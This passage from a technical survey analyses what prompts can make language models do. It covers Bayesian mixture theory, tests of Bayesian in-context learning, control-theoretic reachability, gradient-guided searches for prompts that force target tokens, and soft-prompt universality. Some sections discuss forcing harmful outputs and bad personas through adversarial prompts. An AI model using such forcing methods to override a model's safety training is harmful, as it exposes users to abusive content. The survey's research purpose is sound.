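The second stand-in does better, since its divergence from the chat model falls toward zero. But the estimate of $\log(1/\alpha)$, the total divergence allowed, comes from the divergence before the first sentence, so that sentence alone would use up the total. A straight-line fall to zero over three sentences adds up to twice the starting value. So if this stand-in is a component at all, its weight is much smaller than the estimated $\alpha$, roughly the square of it. The experiment does show that text from a badly behaved model was an effective attack on one chat model from 2023.

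### Is learning from a prompt Bayesian?

Researchers can also test the theorem's mechanism, Bayesian updating, without isolating any component. Xie and colleagues proved in 2022 that an ideal predictor trained on a suitable mixture of hidden processes learns from examples by Bayesian updating. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that this result does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

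Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test based on what a model predicts about its own future output. Suppose a model has read 50 flips of a coin of unknown bias. A Bayesian who treats the flips as interchangeable gives heads the same probability on flip 51 as on flip 60:

$$P(z_{n+1}=\text{heads}\mid z_1\dots z_n)=P(z_{n+k}=\text{heads}\mid z_1\dots z_n).$$

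The right-hand side averages over the flips that the model itself generates in between. Making up flips provides no information about the coin, so on average it should not change the prediction. This is called the martingale property.

Falck and colleagues ran the test on six models, including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and, in some settings, GPT-4. They compared each model's continuations with those of an exact Bayesian calculation. With 50 observed coin flips and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the expected range, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Failures were more common with 100 generated flips. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records written in words. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

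Some of the failures on long continuations could come from small errors that accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of straying from the Bayesian calculation at each flip, it will stray at least once in 22% of 25-flip runs and 63% of 100-flip runs. Falck and colleagues make this point and therefore put more weight on short continuations.

Also, failing the test rules out only mixtures whose components each treat the data as independent draws, like a collection of coins. Wolf's components can depend on the order of the data in any way, as real writing does, so a model could fail the test and still be the kind of mixture the theorem assumes.

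Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that the size of the violation matters more than its existence. They accept that shuffling the examples in a prompt changes a model's predictions, which an exact Bayesian calculation would not allow. They measure the violation by the extra bits needed to encode the next symbol with the model's probabilities instead of the Bayesian ones. After 256 examples with two possible symbols, the excess was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14B version. With four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022. These figures are for predictions blended with 1% of a uniform guess to prevent probabilities near zero.

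Approximate updating could be enough for the theorem. If each bad sentence moves the log odds by only half of what Bayes' rule prescribes, the sufficient prompt is twice as long, but it still exists. The argument requires that the shifts add up without limit and that the model's output follows the resulting odds.

But a low average loss does not show that a model matches the Bayesian predictions for rare behavior. If the Bayesian calculation gives an outcome a probability of $10^{-9}$ and the model gives it $10^{-20}$, the mismatch adds less than a ten-millionth of a bit to the average loss. A model could match the Bayesian predictions almost perfectly on coin flips and still lack anything like the one-in-485-million component of the earlier example.

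### How much does each piece of evidence count?

Coin flips can also test whether models update by the right amount. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of their errors come from poor starting assumptions about the coin. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, got a less favorable result from seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They showed each model 100 flips, one per turn, and recorded the probability it gave to heads next. With 75 heads in 100 flips, the Bayesian answer is 76/102, or about 0.75. The models' estimates moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. The smaller models' estimates also depended on whether the flips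 arrived in one message or over many turns.

Newer models can follow Bayes' rule much more closely if they reason first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models the complete statistics of eight invented protein classes and asked for the probability of each class after every experiment. Without reasoning, all five models tested, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian experimenter did. With reasoning, the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 models came close to the exact answer. In a harder version with no closed-form solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results until the researchers let it run code. It then matched the ideal experimenter.

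Telling a model to be Bayesian is less reliable. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models deviated from Bayesian updating even when the prompt asked for it.

These protein and persuasion tests bear only indirectly on the theorem, because they measure whether a model can work out a probability when asked. The theorem is about the probabilities with which the model itself writes polite or abusive text. A model could be excellent at calculating probabilities without its own behavior following Bayes' rule.

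### Personas and many examples

Experiments that fill a prompt with examples of a bad persona come closer to the theorem's setting. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read up to 128 yes-or-no answers in the voice of a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. The researchers also used activation steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal states while it runs. They modeled the log odds of an answer that fits the persona as

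$$b+am+gN^{1-\eta},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the strength of the steering, and $a$, $b$, $g$ and $\eta$ are fitted numbers. In Bayesian terms, $b$ is the starting log odds, steering shifts it, and the examples add evidence at a slowing rate. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. For the number of examples at which the persona takes over, the correlation was 0.97.

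This evidence strongly supports the shape of the theorem's curve, with little change at first and then a rapid switch. It supports the mechanism less strongly, because the formula fits averages over many prompts better than individual prompts, and the held-out cases involved the same personas at other steering strengths.

Other formulas can fit such curves equally well. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve for the probability of the next example after $n$ examples of the same kind:

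$$\frac{\rho\,p^{Kn+1}+\rho'\,q^{Kn+1}}{\rho\,p^{Kn}+\rho'\,q^{Kn}}.$$

This is again a mixture of two components. The first has starting weight $\rho$ and gives each example probability $p$, the second has starting weight $\rho'$ and gives each example probability $q$, and $K$ sets how much one example counts. Its average normalized error was 0.163 on seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Three curves with no Bayesian derivation had errors of 0.160, 0.164 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant, so Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

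Their fits match the theorem's account of safety training. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had lower starting weights for unsafe behaviors than the base version, but with enough examples the fitted weights still rose to their maximum. However, rival curves fit about as well, so interpreting a fitted number as the weight of a component goes beyond what the fits show.

Arora and colleagues also trained small models on text from five known random processes, so the training data really were a mixture. The fitted starting weights were roughly equal, as they should have been. When they fine-tuned the models on only one process, small amounts of training mostly lowered the weights of the other four. Larger amounts also lowered the probabilities those four gave to their own typical text, and bigger models needed more training before this happened. In the theorem's terms, enough training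 can damage the ill-behaved component itself, and a longer prompt cannot repair that damage.

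## Which outputs can a prompt force?

Under the mixture theorem's conditions, a long enough prompt makes a model's output bad on average. An operator may want something more definite, such as one particular word every time. Control theorists have long studied this kind of problem for machines. The state of a car, for example, is its position and direction, and the control inputs are the steering wheel and the pedals. The reachable set contains every state the driver can bring the car to from its current state, perhaps within a time limit. A system is controllable if an operator can bring it from any state to any other.

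### The model as a system to steer

Bhargava and colleagues apply these terms to language models. The state is the whole text so far. At each step the operator can append a token or let the model append one. The output is the last few tokens of the text. Unlike a car, this system moves in discrete steps, its state keeps growing, and the operator and the model can't act at the same moment.

In their version of the problem, the operator controls only the beginning of the text. A prompt $u$ of at most $k$ tokens comes first, then an imposed text $x_0$ that the operator can't change, and then the model's continuation. If $G(u+x_0)$ is the continuation under greedy decoding, the reachable set is

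$$\mathcal R^k(x_0)=\{\,G(u+x_0)\;:\;|u|\le k\,\}.$$

The model is controllable if, for every imposed text, this set contains every possible output when $k$ has no limit. If $k$ is limited, there are too few prompts to reach every long output, so no model could meet this definition.

Bhargava and colleagues therefore use a graded measure. They call a model "$k$-$\epsilon$ controllable" on a collection of imposed texts and target outputs if prompts of at most $k$ tokens can reach at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the targets. The prompt can be different for each target. For example, if prompts of up to 10 tokens reach 970 of 1,000 targets, the model is controllable with $k=10$ and $\epsilon=0.03$.

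The reachable set also depends on what the operator can change. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, distinguish changes to the input, to the model's parameters and to its internal activations. According to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026), activation steering almost surely puts a model into internal states that no prompt can produce. Researchers who produce a behavior by steering have therefore not shown that a prompt could produce it. A prompt might still do so, since a different internal state may lead to the same words.

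### Restricting the question to meaningful sentences

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) had already applied control theory to chatbots in *Taming AI Bots*. In their account, a well-trained model can reach any meaningful sentence with some small probability, but it is controllable only if every such sentence has a starting text that makes the model almost certain to produce it. Meaningful sentences are those that can be built by cutting, joining and completing pieces of text from the Internet. This excludes nearly all strings of tokens, because they are gibberish.

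Soatto and colleagues conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable in the space of meanings, where a meaning is a group of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent. But one of their premises already contains most of this conclusion. They postulate that in a well-trained model, each meaning in effect leads to exactly one other, and exactly one leads to it. A user who wants a certain meaning then only has to find the one that leads to it. They call this postulate the "most fragile element" of their analysis and say that the experiments needed to test it are not feasible today.

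They also prove a sufficient condition for controlling the last few tokens of a conversation in which the user and the model take turns adding one token each. As the user varies a single token of the context and keeps the rest fixed, the model's next token must take each value in the vocabulary exactly once. LLaMA-7B fails this condition if we apply it to greedy outputs, because Petrov and colleagues got fewer distinct completions from the model than the number of one-token prompts they tried.

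Bhargava and colleagues object to the restriction itself because users can type gibberish. Soatto and colleagues say their analysis can't predict what a model will do with gibberish. The objection matters in practice because automated searches for prompts often start from random tokens and don't favor readable text.

### Why attention limits a short prompt

Without that restriction, Bhargava and colleagues prove that no prompt of a given length can force certain outputs from a single attention layer. Attention averages over the prompt and the imposed text together, and a short prompt may not have enough weight to cancel the imposed text's contribution.

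The operator can choose any $k$ vectors $u_1,\dots,u_k$ no longer than $M_u$, so at this layer the theorem covers soft prompts as well as text. The imposed text supplies $m$ vectors $x_1,\dots,x_m$, none longer than $M_x$. The operator wants the layer's output at position $i$ of the imposed text to be a certain vector $y^*$.

The first step is to split the output into two parts. Let $a_{ij}=\exp\left((W_Qx_i)^\top(W_Ku_j)/\sqrt d\right)$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to the prompt vector $u_j$ before normalization, where $d$ is now the length of a key. Let $D_i$ be the sum of these weights over the prompt, and $g_i$ the same sum over the imposed text. If $y_i^0$ is what the layer would output with no prompt at all, then

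$$y_i=\underbrace{\frac{1}{g_i+D_i}\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_{ij}W_Vu_j}_{\text{from the prompt}}+\underbrace{\frac{g_i}{g_i+D_i}\,y_i^0}_{\text{from the imposed text}}.$$

A prompt can therefore add a part of its own and shrink the part from the imposed text, but it cannot change that second part's direction.

Next comes a bound on the prompt's part. The largest singular value of a matrix is the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Write $\sigma_Q$, $\sigma_K$ and $\sigma_V$ for the largest singular values of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The query at position $i$ has length at most $\sigma_QM_x$ and each prompt key has length at most $\sigma_KM_u$, so no score can exceed

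$$S=\frac{\sigma_Q\sigma_KM_uM_x}{\sqrt d}.$$

Each weight $a_{ij}$ is then at most $e^S$, so their sum $D_i$ is at most $ke^S$. Each value vector $W_Vu_j$ has length at most $\sigma_VM_u$, so the prompt's part has length at most $\frac{D_i}{g_i+D_i}\,\sigma_VM_u$.

The last step compares the two parts at right angles to the target. If the output is to equal $y^*$, nothing may be left over in any direction perpendicular to $y^*$, so whatever the imposed text contributes there, the prompt has to cancel. Let $y^0_{i,\perp}$ be the perpendicular part of $y_i^0$. The imposed text contributes $\frac{g_i}{g_i+D_i}\,y^0_{i,\perp}$, and the prompt can cancel at most the length just computed. Both carry the same denominator, which drops out. Since $D_i\le ke^S$, no prompt of $k$ vectors can produce $y^*$ if

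$$\left\|y^0_{i,\perp}\right\|>k\cdot\frac{e^S\sigma_VM_u}{g_i}.$$

Suppose $S=2$, $\sigma_VM_u=1$ and $g_i=100$, as with 50 imposed tokens that have an average weight of 2. Each prompt vector adds about 0.074 to the right-hand side. If the unprompted output has length 1 and the target is perpendicular to it, the left-hand side is 1, and no prompt of up to 13 vectors can produce the target. If the target is 30 degrees away, the left-hand side is 0.5, and the theorem rules out prompts of up to six vectors.

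A longer imposed text is harder to overcome because each additional token adds a positive term to $g_i$, which lowers the threshold, and a lower threshold excludes more targets. This follows from the inequality of Bhargava and colleagues, although they suggest in an appendix that a larger $g_i$ may instead make outputs easier to reach.

The bound is very sensitive to $S$. In this example, with $S=5$ and all else unchanged, each prompt vector adds about 1.5, and the theorem doesn't exclude even a one-token prompt. $S$ is also a worst case, reached only when queries and keys line up with the directions the matrices stretch most. Bhargava and colleagues note that the bound is loose when a few singular values are large and most are small.

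The condition is sufficient for a target to be unreachable but not necessary, so it can also miss targets that no prompt can reach. Suppose $y^*$ points in the same direction as the unprompted output but is a thousand times as long. It has no part perpendicular to that output, so the theorem doesn't exclude it. But attention only averages value vectors, and an average can't be longer than the longest of them, so with $M_u$ fixed, no prompt of any length will produce this target.

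### What one layer leaves open

A language model has dozens of layers, but the argument applies only to the first. There, the vectors $x_1,\dots,x_m$ come straight from the imposed text, and the prompt can't change them. By the second layer, they already depend on the prompt, so $g_i$ and $y_i^0$ are no longer fixed. Bhargava and colleagues leave the multi-layer case as an open problem.

Even if no prompt can produce a particular final vector, a prompt may still be able to force the token that vector would yield. The prompt only has to give that token the highest score, and a whole region of final vectors does that. To prove that the token is unreachable, the theorem would have to exclude the entire region.

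Even within one layer, the parts around attention can change which outputs are reachable. Transformers normally add a layer's input to its output, which is called a residual connection, and normalize the vectors that go into attention. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that attention with normalization and a residual connection is always surjective, meaning that every possible output vector comes from some input. They also prove that softmax attention alone is not surjective for a substantial share of weight settings.

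The proof of the positive result is short. For a single vector, the component computes $h(x)=f(N(x))+x$, where $N$ normalizes and $f$ is any continuous function. Normalized vectors have bounded length, so $f(N(x))$ never exceeds some length $M$. To hit a target $y$, one needs an input with

$$x=y-f(N(x)).$$

The right-hand side always lies within a distance $M$ of $y$, so it maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of this kind sends at least one point to itself, and that point is the required input. The same argument works for a sequence of vectors, and a stack of surjective components is also surjective.

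Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrate this on GPT-2, a model from 2019. They found input vectors whose last-layer outputs decode to a 37-word sentence from a *New York Times* article published in 2025. But they chose the vectors at every position freely, whereas Bhargava and colleagues hold the imposed text fixed and limit the length of the prompt's vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab also read off all the words at once instead of letting the model generate them one by one. They say that their theorems do not directly apply to text prompts. Neither result therefore establishes which words a text prompt can force a given model to produce.

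### Searching for forcing prompts

In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues looked for such prompts directly. As imposed texts, they used passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each passage, they picked one target token and searched for a prompt of up to 10 tokens that would make the target the model's greedy choice.

For prompts of one to three tokens, the search built the prompt backwards by trying every token in the vocabulary in front of the text, keeping the one that made the target most probable, and repeating. For prompts of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, it used greedy coordinate gradient, which starts from random tokens and uses gradients to suggest promising replacements. One run of this second method took about two minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters.

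The share of targets for which the search found a working prompt depended heavily on how the researchers chose the targets:

| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token in the article | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| Each of the model's 75 most probable tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Drawn uniformly by rank from the whole vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

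The first row reports the easiest test, because a model trained to predict text often already ranks the true next token highly. This test used 5,000 passages for each of the smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40b. The second row covers 1,875 targets for each smaller model, drawn from only 25 passages, and 750 targets for Falcon-40b, drawn from ten. The third row covers 616 targets. The models were open models of that time, and the experiments forced only single tokens, not whole sentences.

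When the target was the true next token, each added prompt token reduced the share of failures by a roughly constant factor. Among the uniformly drawn targets that the search could reach, those that Falcon-7b had ranked near the bottom needed prompts about as long as those ranked near the top. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary the most likely. A developer therefore can't assume that users will be unable to force a token because it has a low probability in ordinary use.

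Finding a prompt that forces a target token proves that the token can be forced, since anyone can run the prompt and check, but a failed search is only weak evidence that no such prompt exists. Bhargava and colleagues put Falcon's vocabulary at 65,536 tokens, which allows about $10^{48}$ prompts of ten tokens, and one run of the gradient-guided search evaluates about 26,000 of them. The search missed 54% of uniformly drawn targets. Some of these may be tokens that no prompt can force, like the target in the model with fixed noise, and others may have prompts that the search didn't find.

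The search can miss a working prompt even at length one, where it tries every token. It keeps only the prompt that gives the target the highest probability, then checks whether the target is the most likely next token. Suppose one prompt gives the target a probability of 0.40 and a rival 0.45, while another gives the target 0.30 and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of tokens. The second prompt produces the target under greedy decoding, but the search discards it and keeps the first. All the percentages in the table are therefore lower bounds on what prompts can reach.

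### Sampling prompts at random

When a search fails to find a prompt that produces an outcome, it gives no error bar for the conclusion that no such prompt exists. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) obtain an error bar by fixing a way of drawing prompts at random and asking which outcomes those prompts produce, rather than whether any prompt at all produces a given outcome. They treat the model as a black box, so their method needs no assumptions about its architecture.

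They first choose something to measure about the output, such as a formality score between 0 and 1, and sort the possible values into $N$ bins. They then draw prompts until they have probably seen every bin that a random prompt hits with a probability of at least $p$. A single draw misses such a bin with a probability of at most $1-p$, and $m$ independent draws all miss it with a probability of at most $(1-p)^m$. There are at most $N$ such bins, so the chance of missing at least one is no more than $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, the tester needs

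$$m\ge\frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

draws. Cheng and colleagues add that $m$ should be at least $N$, which makes no difference in the examples here.

Suppose there are two outcomes, safe and unsafe, and the tester wants 95% confidence, so $N=2$ and $\delta=0.05$. For $p=0.01$, the formula gives 368 draws. If none of them produces an unsafe output, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that prompts drawn this way produce one less than 1% of the time. For $p=0.000001$, the formula gives about 3.7 million draws. The number of outcomes matters far less. With 100 outcomes instead of two, and $p=0.01$, the tester needs 757 draws.

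In a worked example with eight bins, $p=0.001$ and $\delta=0.05$, Cheng and colleagues give a sample size of 2,204, but the formula gives 5,073. They got the smaller number by using a base-10 logarithm in the numerator and a natural one in the denominator. After 2,204 draws, the bound on the chance of missing a bin is still 88%.

The guarantee depends on how the tester draws the prompts. Suppose a trillion of the $10^{48}$ ten-token prompts for Falcon would force it to output some harmful word. A tester drawing uniformly from these prompts would need about $5\times10^{36}$ of them to be 95% confident of seeing the word. An attacker using a gradient-guided search doesn't draw uniformly and might find one of the trillion in minutes. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees do not transfer to a new distribution of prompts, new starting texts or a new way of measuring the output.

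### Can a user choose how formal a text is?

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to three small open models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Each conversation began with an opening line written by another model. The program then prompted the model for a story with a randomly chosen level of formality, and a separate neural network scored the result. If the score missed the target, the program prompted the model again with the target, the score and whether the text was too formal or too informal, for up to five turns. The models used greedy decoding in the main experiments.

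This setup tests controllability, a stronger property than reachability. A formality level counts as controllable if the sampled requests can reach it, within a tolerance of 0.1, from at least 90% of the opening lines. To estimate the controllable set, Cheng and colleagues computed a reachable set for each of several dozen opening lines and kept only the levels that appeared in every set.

When the request contained no examples, none of the three models covered the full range of formality within five turns, and all leaned towards formal text. When it included five sample sentences with their formality levels, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. Examples helped the first two models more than feedback did, while feedback helped SmolLM3-3B more. Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, coverage rose steadily with size.

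The experiments used $p=0.05$, so they offer no guarantee about levels of formality that fewer than one in twenty of the sampled requests would produce. The failures therefore don't prove that certain levels are impossible for these models. Cheng and colleagues also report checking that the requested formality values "are reachable with some input".

The failures are weaker evidence than the successes for another reason. The method keeps only levels that appear in every reachable set, so a single opening line that can't reach a level removes it. The paper's settings allow no fewer than about 57 sets. If fewer than 90% of opening lines can reach a level, the chance that it appears in all 57 is at most $0.9^{57}$, or about 0.25%. If 95% of opening lines can reach a level and the rest never do, the level is controllable by the paper's definition, but it has only a 5% chance of appearing in all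 57 sets. This contradicts Cheng and colleagues' claim, made in a footnote, that their method never wrongly drops a controllable outcome.

The guarantee is even harder to apply to some of the other tasks. In one, the program requested sentences with a given average word length, from 2 to 10 letters, again to within 0.1. Gemma3-4B covered 61% of this range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B only 7%, although Qwen3-4B had done best on formality. At this precision there are 80 bins. If the requests are spread evenly, even a model that met every request would land in each bin only 1.25% of the time. That is below the 5% threshold, so the sample-size formula gives no guarantee about any of the bins.

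A model can also cover a whole range of outputs without reliably producing the one requested. Two image generators in the same paper reached every level of color saturation, but the correlation between the requested and produced levels was less than 0.1, so a user who wanted pale colors could get them only by luck. In the formality task with examples, Qwen3-4B typically missed the requested score by 0.09. Without examples, and with a single turn, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed by about 0.25, not much better than the 0.33 expected from picking formality levels at random.

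In the conversations, Qwen3-4B came close to one formality target but got stuck above another. Asked for a text that was 25.65% formal, it first wrote a one-sentence complaint about the weather that scored 12.27%, then rephrased it and scored 25.24%. Asked for 96.31%, it kept writing stiff sentences that scored between 99.6% and 99.8%. Its fifth attempt repeated its second word for word, although the program's feedback each time was that the text was too formal.

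In the simplest task, the program asked for an even or an odd number. Although Gemma3-4B can do arithmetic, it fell short of full control even with five examples. But the program had only two opening requests, one for each kind of number, and a fixed formula for feedback, while a user who wanted an even number could have tried any other wording. With greedy decoding, each opening line allowed only two possible conversations.

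## Can soft prompts make a frozen transformer approximate any function?

For any function, a single soft prompt can make a frozen transformer approximate it across all its inputs, if the weights are suitable and the prompt can be as long as needed. Hsu and Lai's proof for random weights gives the simplest explanation. The prompt stores a table of the function's values, and attention averages the entries near the input.

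### How attention reads a stored table

Suppose we know a function's values $y_i$ at a few points $x_i$ and want to estimate it at another point $x$. Nadaraya–Watson regression, a statistical method from 1964, takes a weighted average of the known values and gives nearby points more weight:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_i e^{-(x-x_i)^2/2h^2}\,y_i}{\sum_i e^{-(x-x_i)^2/2h^2}}.$$

The number $h$, called the bandwidth, sets how slowly the weight falls with distance.

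Attention also computes an average weighted by exponentials, so only the exponents have to match. Multiplying out the square gives

$$-\frac{(x-x_i)^2}{2h^2}=\frac{x_i}{h^2}\,x-\frac{x_i^2}{2h^2}-\frac{x^2}{2h^2}.$$

The last term is the same for every stored point, so it cancels out of the fraction. The rest is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant, which an attention score can reproduce.

Take a layer that receives the input as the vector $(x,1,0)$. Its weights are as convenient as possible: a prompt vector $(p_1,p_2,p_3)$ gets the score $p_1x+p_2$ and contributes the value $p_3$. The vector $(x_i/h^2,\,-x_i^2/2h^2,\,y_i)$ then stores one point of the function. Here is the prompt that stores $f(x)=x^2$ at four points, with $h=0.5$:

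| Stored point | Prompt vector | Weight at $x=1$ | Weight at $x=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0.106 | 0.009 |
| 1 | (4, −2, 1) | 0.787 | 0.491 |
| 2 | (8, −8, 4) | 0.106 | 0.491 |
| 3 | (12, −18, 9) | 0.0003 | 0.009 |

The weighted average of the values 0, 1, 4 and 9 is 1.22 at $x=1$, where the true value is 1, and 2.54 at $x=1.5$, where the true value is 2.25. Replacing only the third coordinates makes the same frozen layer approximate a different function.

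Halving the bandwidth lowers the output at 1 to 1.001, but the output at 1.5 is still 2.5, because the layer now averages the two nearest values and gives the others almost no weight. Good accuracy everywhere requires both a narrow bandwidth and many stored points.

But the input also attends to itself. In this layer, that adds a fifth entry with the value 0, which lowers the output at 1.5 to 2.06. Hsu and Lai correct this by adding a constant $b$ to the second coordinate of every prompt vector, which multiplies the weight of each stored point by $e^b$. With $b=5$, the output returns to 2.53.

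### A transformer that already contains every function

The first universality theorem, by Wang and colleagues, uses a cruder method. Inputs and outputs are sequences of $T$ vectors, each with $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. The functions are Lipschitz, meaning the output changes at most $C$ times as fast as the input.

The proof rounds every number to a grid. If the input and output are single numbers, each rounded to one of ten levels, there are $10^{10}$ possible functions, because each of the ten inputs can be assigned any of ten outputs. Wang and colleagues construct a transformer that stores the output for every combination of function and input, so the prompt only has to select the function. Ten prompt vectors with one coordinate each, rounded to the same ten levels, have exactly $10^{10}$ settings, one for each function.

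With a grid step of $\delta$, numbering all the functions this way takes

$$T\left(\frac1\delta\right)^{dT}$$

prompt vectors. At ten levels, inputs of three tokens with one number each need 3,000 vectors, and inputs of ten such tokens need 100 billion.

This count includes functions whose values change more sharply than the Lipschitz condition allows. In the single-number example with $C=1$, neighboring entries can differ by at most one level. That leaves no more than $10\times3^9=196{,}830$ functions, and six prompt vectors are enough to number them. The full count therefore gives a prompt length that is sufficient but can be much longer than necessary.

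### One attention head with a long prefix

Petrov and colleagues (2024) replace the list of functions with a stored table like the one above. Their inputs lie on a sphere, so all vectors have the same length and a larger dot product always means a smaller distance. If lengths varied, a long prompt vector could outweigh one nearer to the input. The restriction has some basis in practice, because the normalization step in modern transformers puts vectors on a sphere.

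Each prefix vector stores a point on the sphere and the function's value at that point in separate coordinates, so the head has to be three times as wide as the input. The same head can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy by changing only the prefix, whereas Wang and colleagues need a deeper transformer for greater accuracy.

For a sphere of dimension $m\ge8$ and a largest allowed error of $\epsilon$, a sufficient prefix length grows as

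$$\epsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}.$$

At $m=8$ the exponent is 378. With training instead of prompting, the number of parameters needed would normally grow as $\epsilon^{-m}$, so the exponent would be 8. Petrov and colleagues say their bound may be far from tight, and they leave open whether prompting is inherently less efficient than training.

The construction uses $T+2$ attention layers for sequences of $T$ tokens. The first two layers pack all the numbers in the input into a single number by interleaving their digits, and each of the other layers computes the output at one position. This relies on exact arithmetic. For ten tokens with nine coordinates each, keeping just ten binary digits per coordinate requires a number with 900 binary digits, while the common 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 significant binary digits.

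### Few layers, but enormous ones

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, return to the numbered list of functions. They reduce the transformer to one attention head and two feed-forward layers, the small networks that process each position separately. For a root-mean-square error of $\epsilon$, their sufficient prompt length is

$$T\left(\frac{2C\sqrt{dT}}{\epsilon}\right)^{dT}.$$

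For functions of a single number with $C=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this comes to 20 vectors. But the feed-forward layers must store the answer for every combination of prompt and input, which takes about $10^{29}$ neurons in this example, using the neuron count in the proof. The paper calls these the "simplest possible transformers", which is true only of the number of layers.

The same construction can memorize a dataset: some prompt makes the transformer reproduce every output in the dataset to within $\epsilon$. The theorem assumes that the input-output pairs come from a function with Lipschitz constant $C$, although Hu and colleagues say that memorization needs no assumption about the data. Two inputs 0.01 apart with outputs 0.5 apart require a $C$ of at least 50, and a larger $C$ means a longer prompt.

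They also describe their prompt length as a lower bound on what memorization requires, but the proof shows only that this length is enough for their construction, not that shorter prompts fail. *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* proves that a different transformer, of constant size, can memorize $n$ pairs with much shorter prompts. Their length is about $\sqrt{nN}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the sequence length. This grows more slowly than $n$, so each prompt vector has to encode more pairs as $n$ increases.

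### A prompt that describes another network

A table of values is an inefficient way to describe a smooth function, since a few values can be used to estimate those in between. In *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*, Nakada, Ji and colleagues (2025) instead store the parameters of a second neural network in the prompt. The transformer runs this "virtual" network layer by layer. At each step, it computes a vector and appends it to the sequence for use in the next step.

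To approximate a function of $p$ numbers with $s$ continuous derivatives within error $\epsilon$, a prompt length that grows as $\epsilon^{-p/(2s)}$ is enough, so smoother functions need shorter prompts. If the transformer's first layer uses a special activation function, a fixed number of prompt vectors is enough for any accuracy, but higher accuracy then requires more digits in the numbers that make up those vectors.

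The transformer in this proof differs from a language model in two important ways: its attention uses ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, instead of softmax, and it outputs vectors instead of sampling tokens. The proof gives a sufficient length for vector prompts in a purpose-built model, which doesn't predict how a trained model will respond to a more detailed instruction. The theory is therefore weak support for familiar advice such as writing longer prompts and removing irrelevant text, though Nakada and colleagues argue that it justifies this advice.

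### Random weights are enough

All of these transformers have weights chosen to make the proof work. Hsu and Lai show that a stored table needs no such choice. In the worked example, each prompt vector could be written down directly because the weights were convenient. With other weights, the vector $p_i$ has to solve a set of linear equations:

$$M p_i=\begin{pmatrix}x_i/h^2\\-x_i^2/2h^2+b\\y_i\end{pmatrix}.$$

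The first two rows of $M$ come from the query and key matrices and determine the score. The last row comes from the value matrix. For example, suppose

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

To store the point $x_i=1$ with the value 1, with $h=0.5$ and $b=0$, the right-hand side must be $(4,-2,1)$. The solution is $p_i=(3.5,\,0.5,\,-2.5)$. This vector has the same score and value in the new layer as $(4,-2,1)$ had in the old one.

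Such a solution exists for every stored point if no row of $M$ is a linear combination of the others. Weights drawn from a normal distribution meet this condition with probability one if the layer has at least two more dimensions than the input. Hsu and Lai prove a similar result when the maps into and out of the attention layer are random too.

Their functions are Hölder, which means that for some constant $L$ and some $a$ between 0 and 1,

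$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|^a.$$

With $a=1$, this is the Lipschitz condition. The inputs lie on a smooth surface of dimension $d$, which may sit inside a space with many more dimensions. The $n$ stored points are a random sample from that surface, and their values may contain noise. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the mean squared error shrinks as

$$n^{-2a/(2a+d)}.$$

No method can achieve a faster rate on noisy data of this kind. The rate depends on the dimension of the surface, so inputs with a thousand coordinates that all lie on one curve count as one-dimensional.

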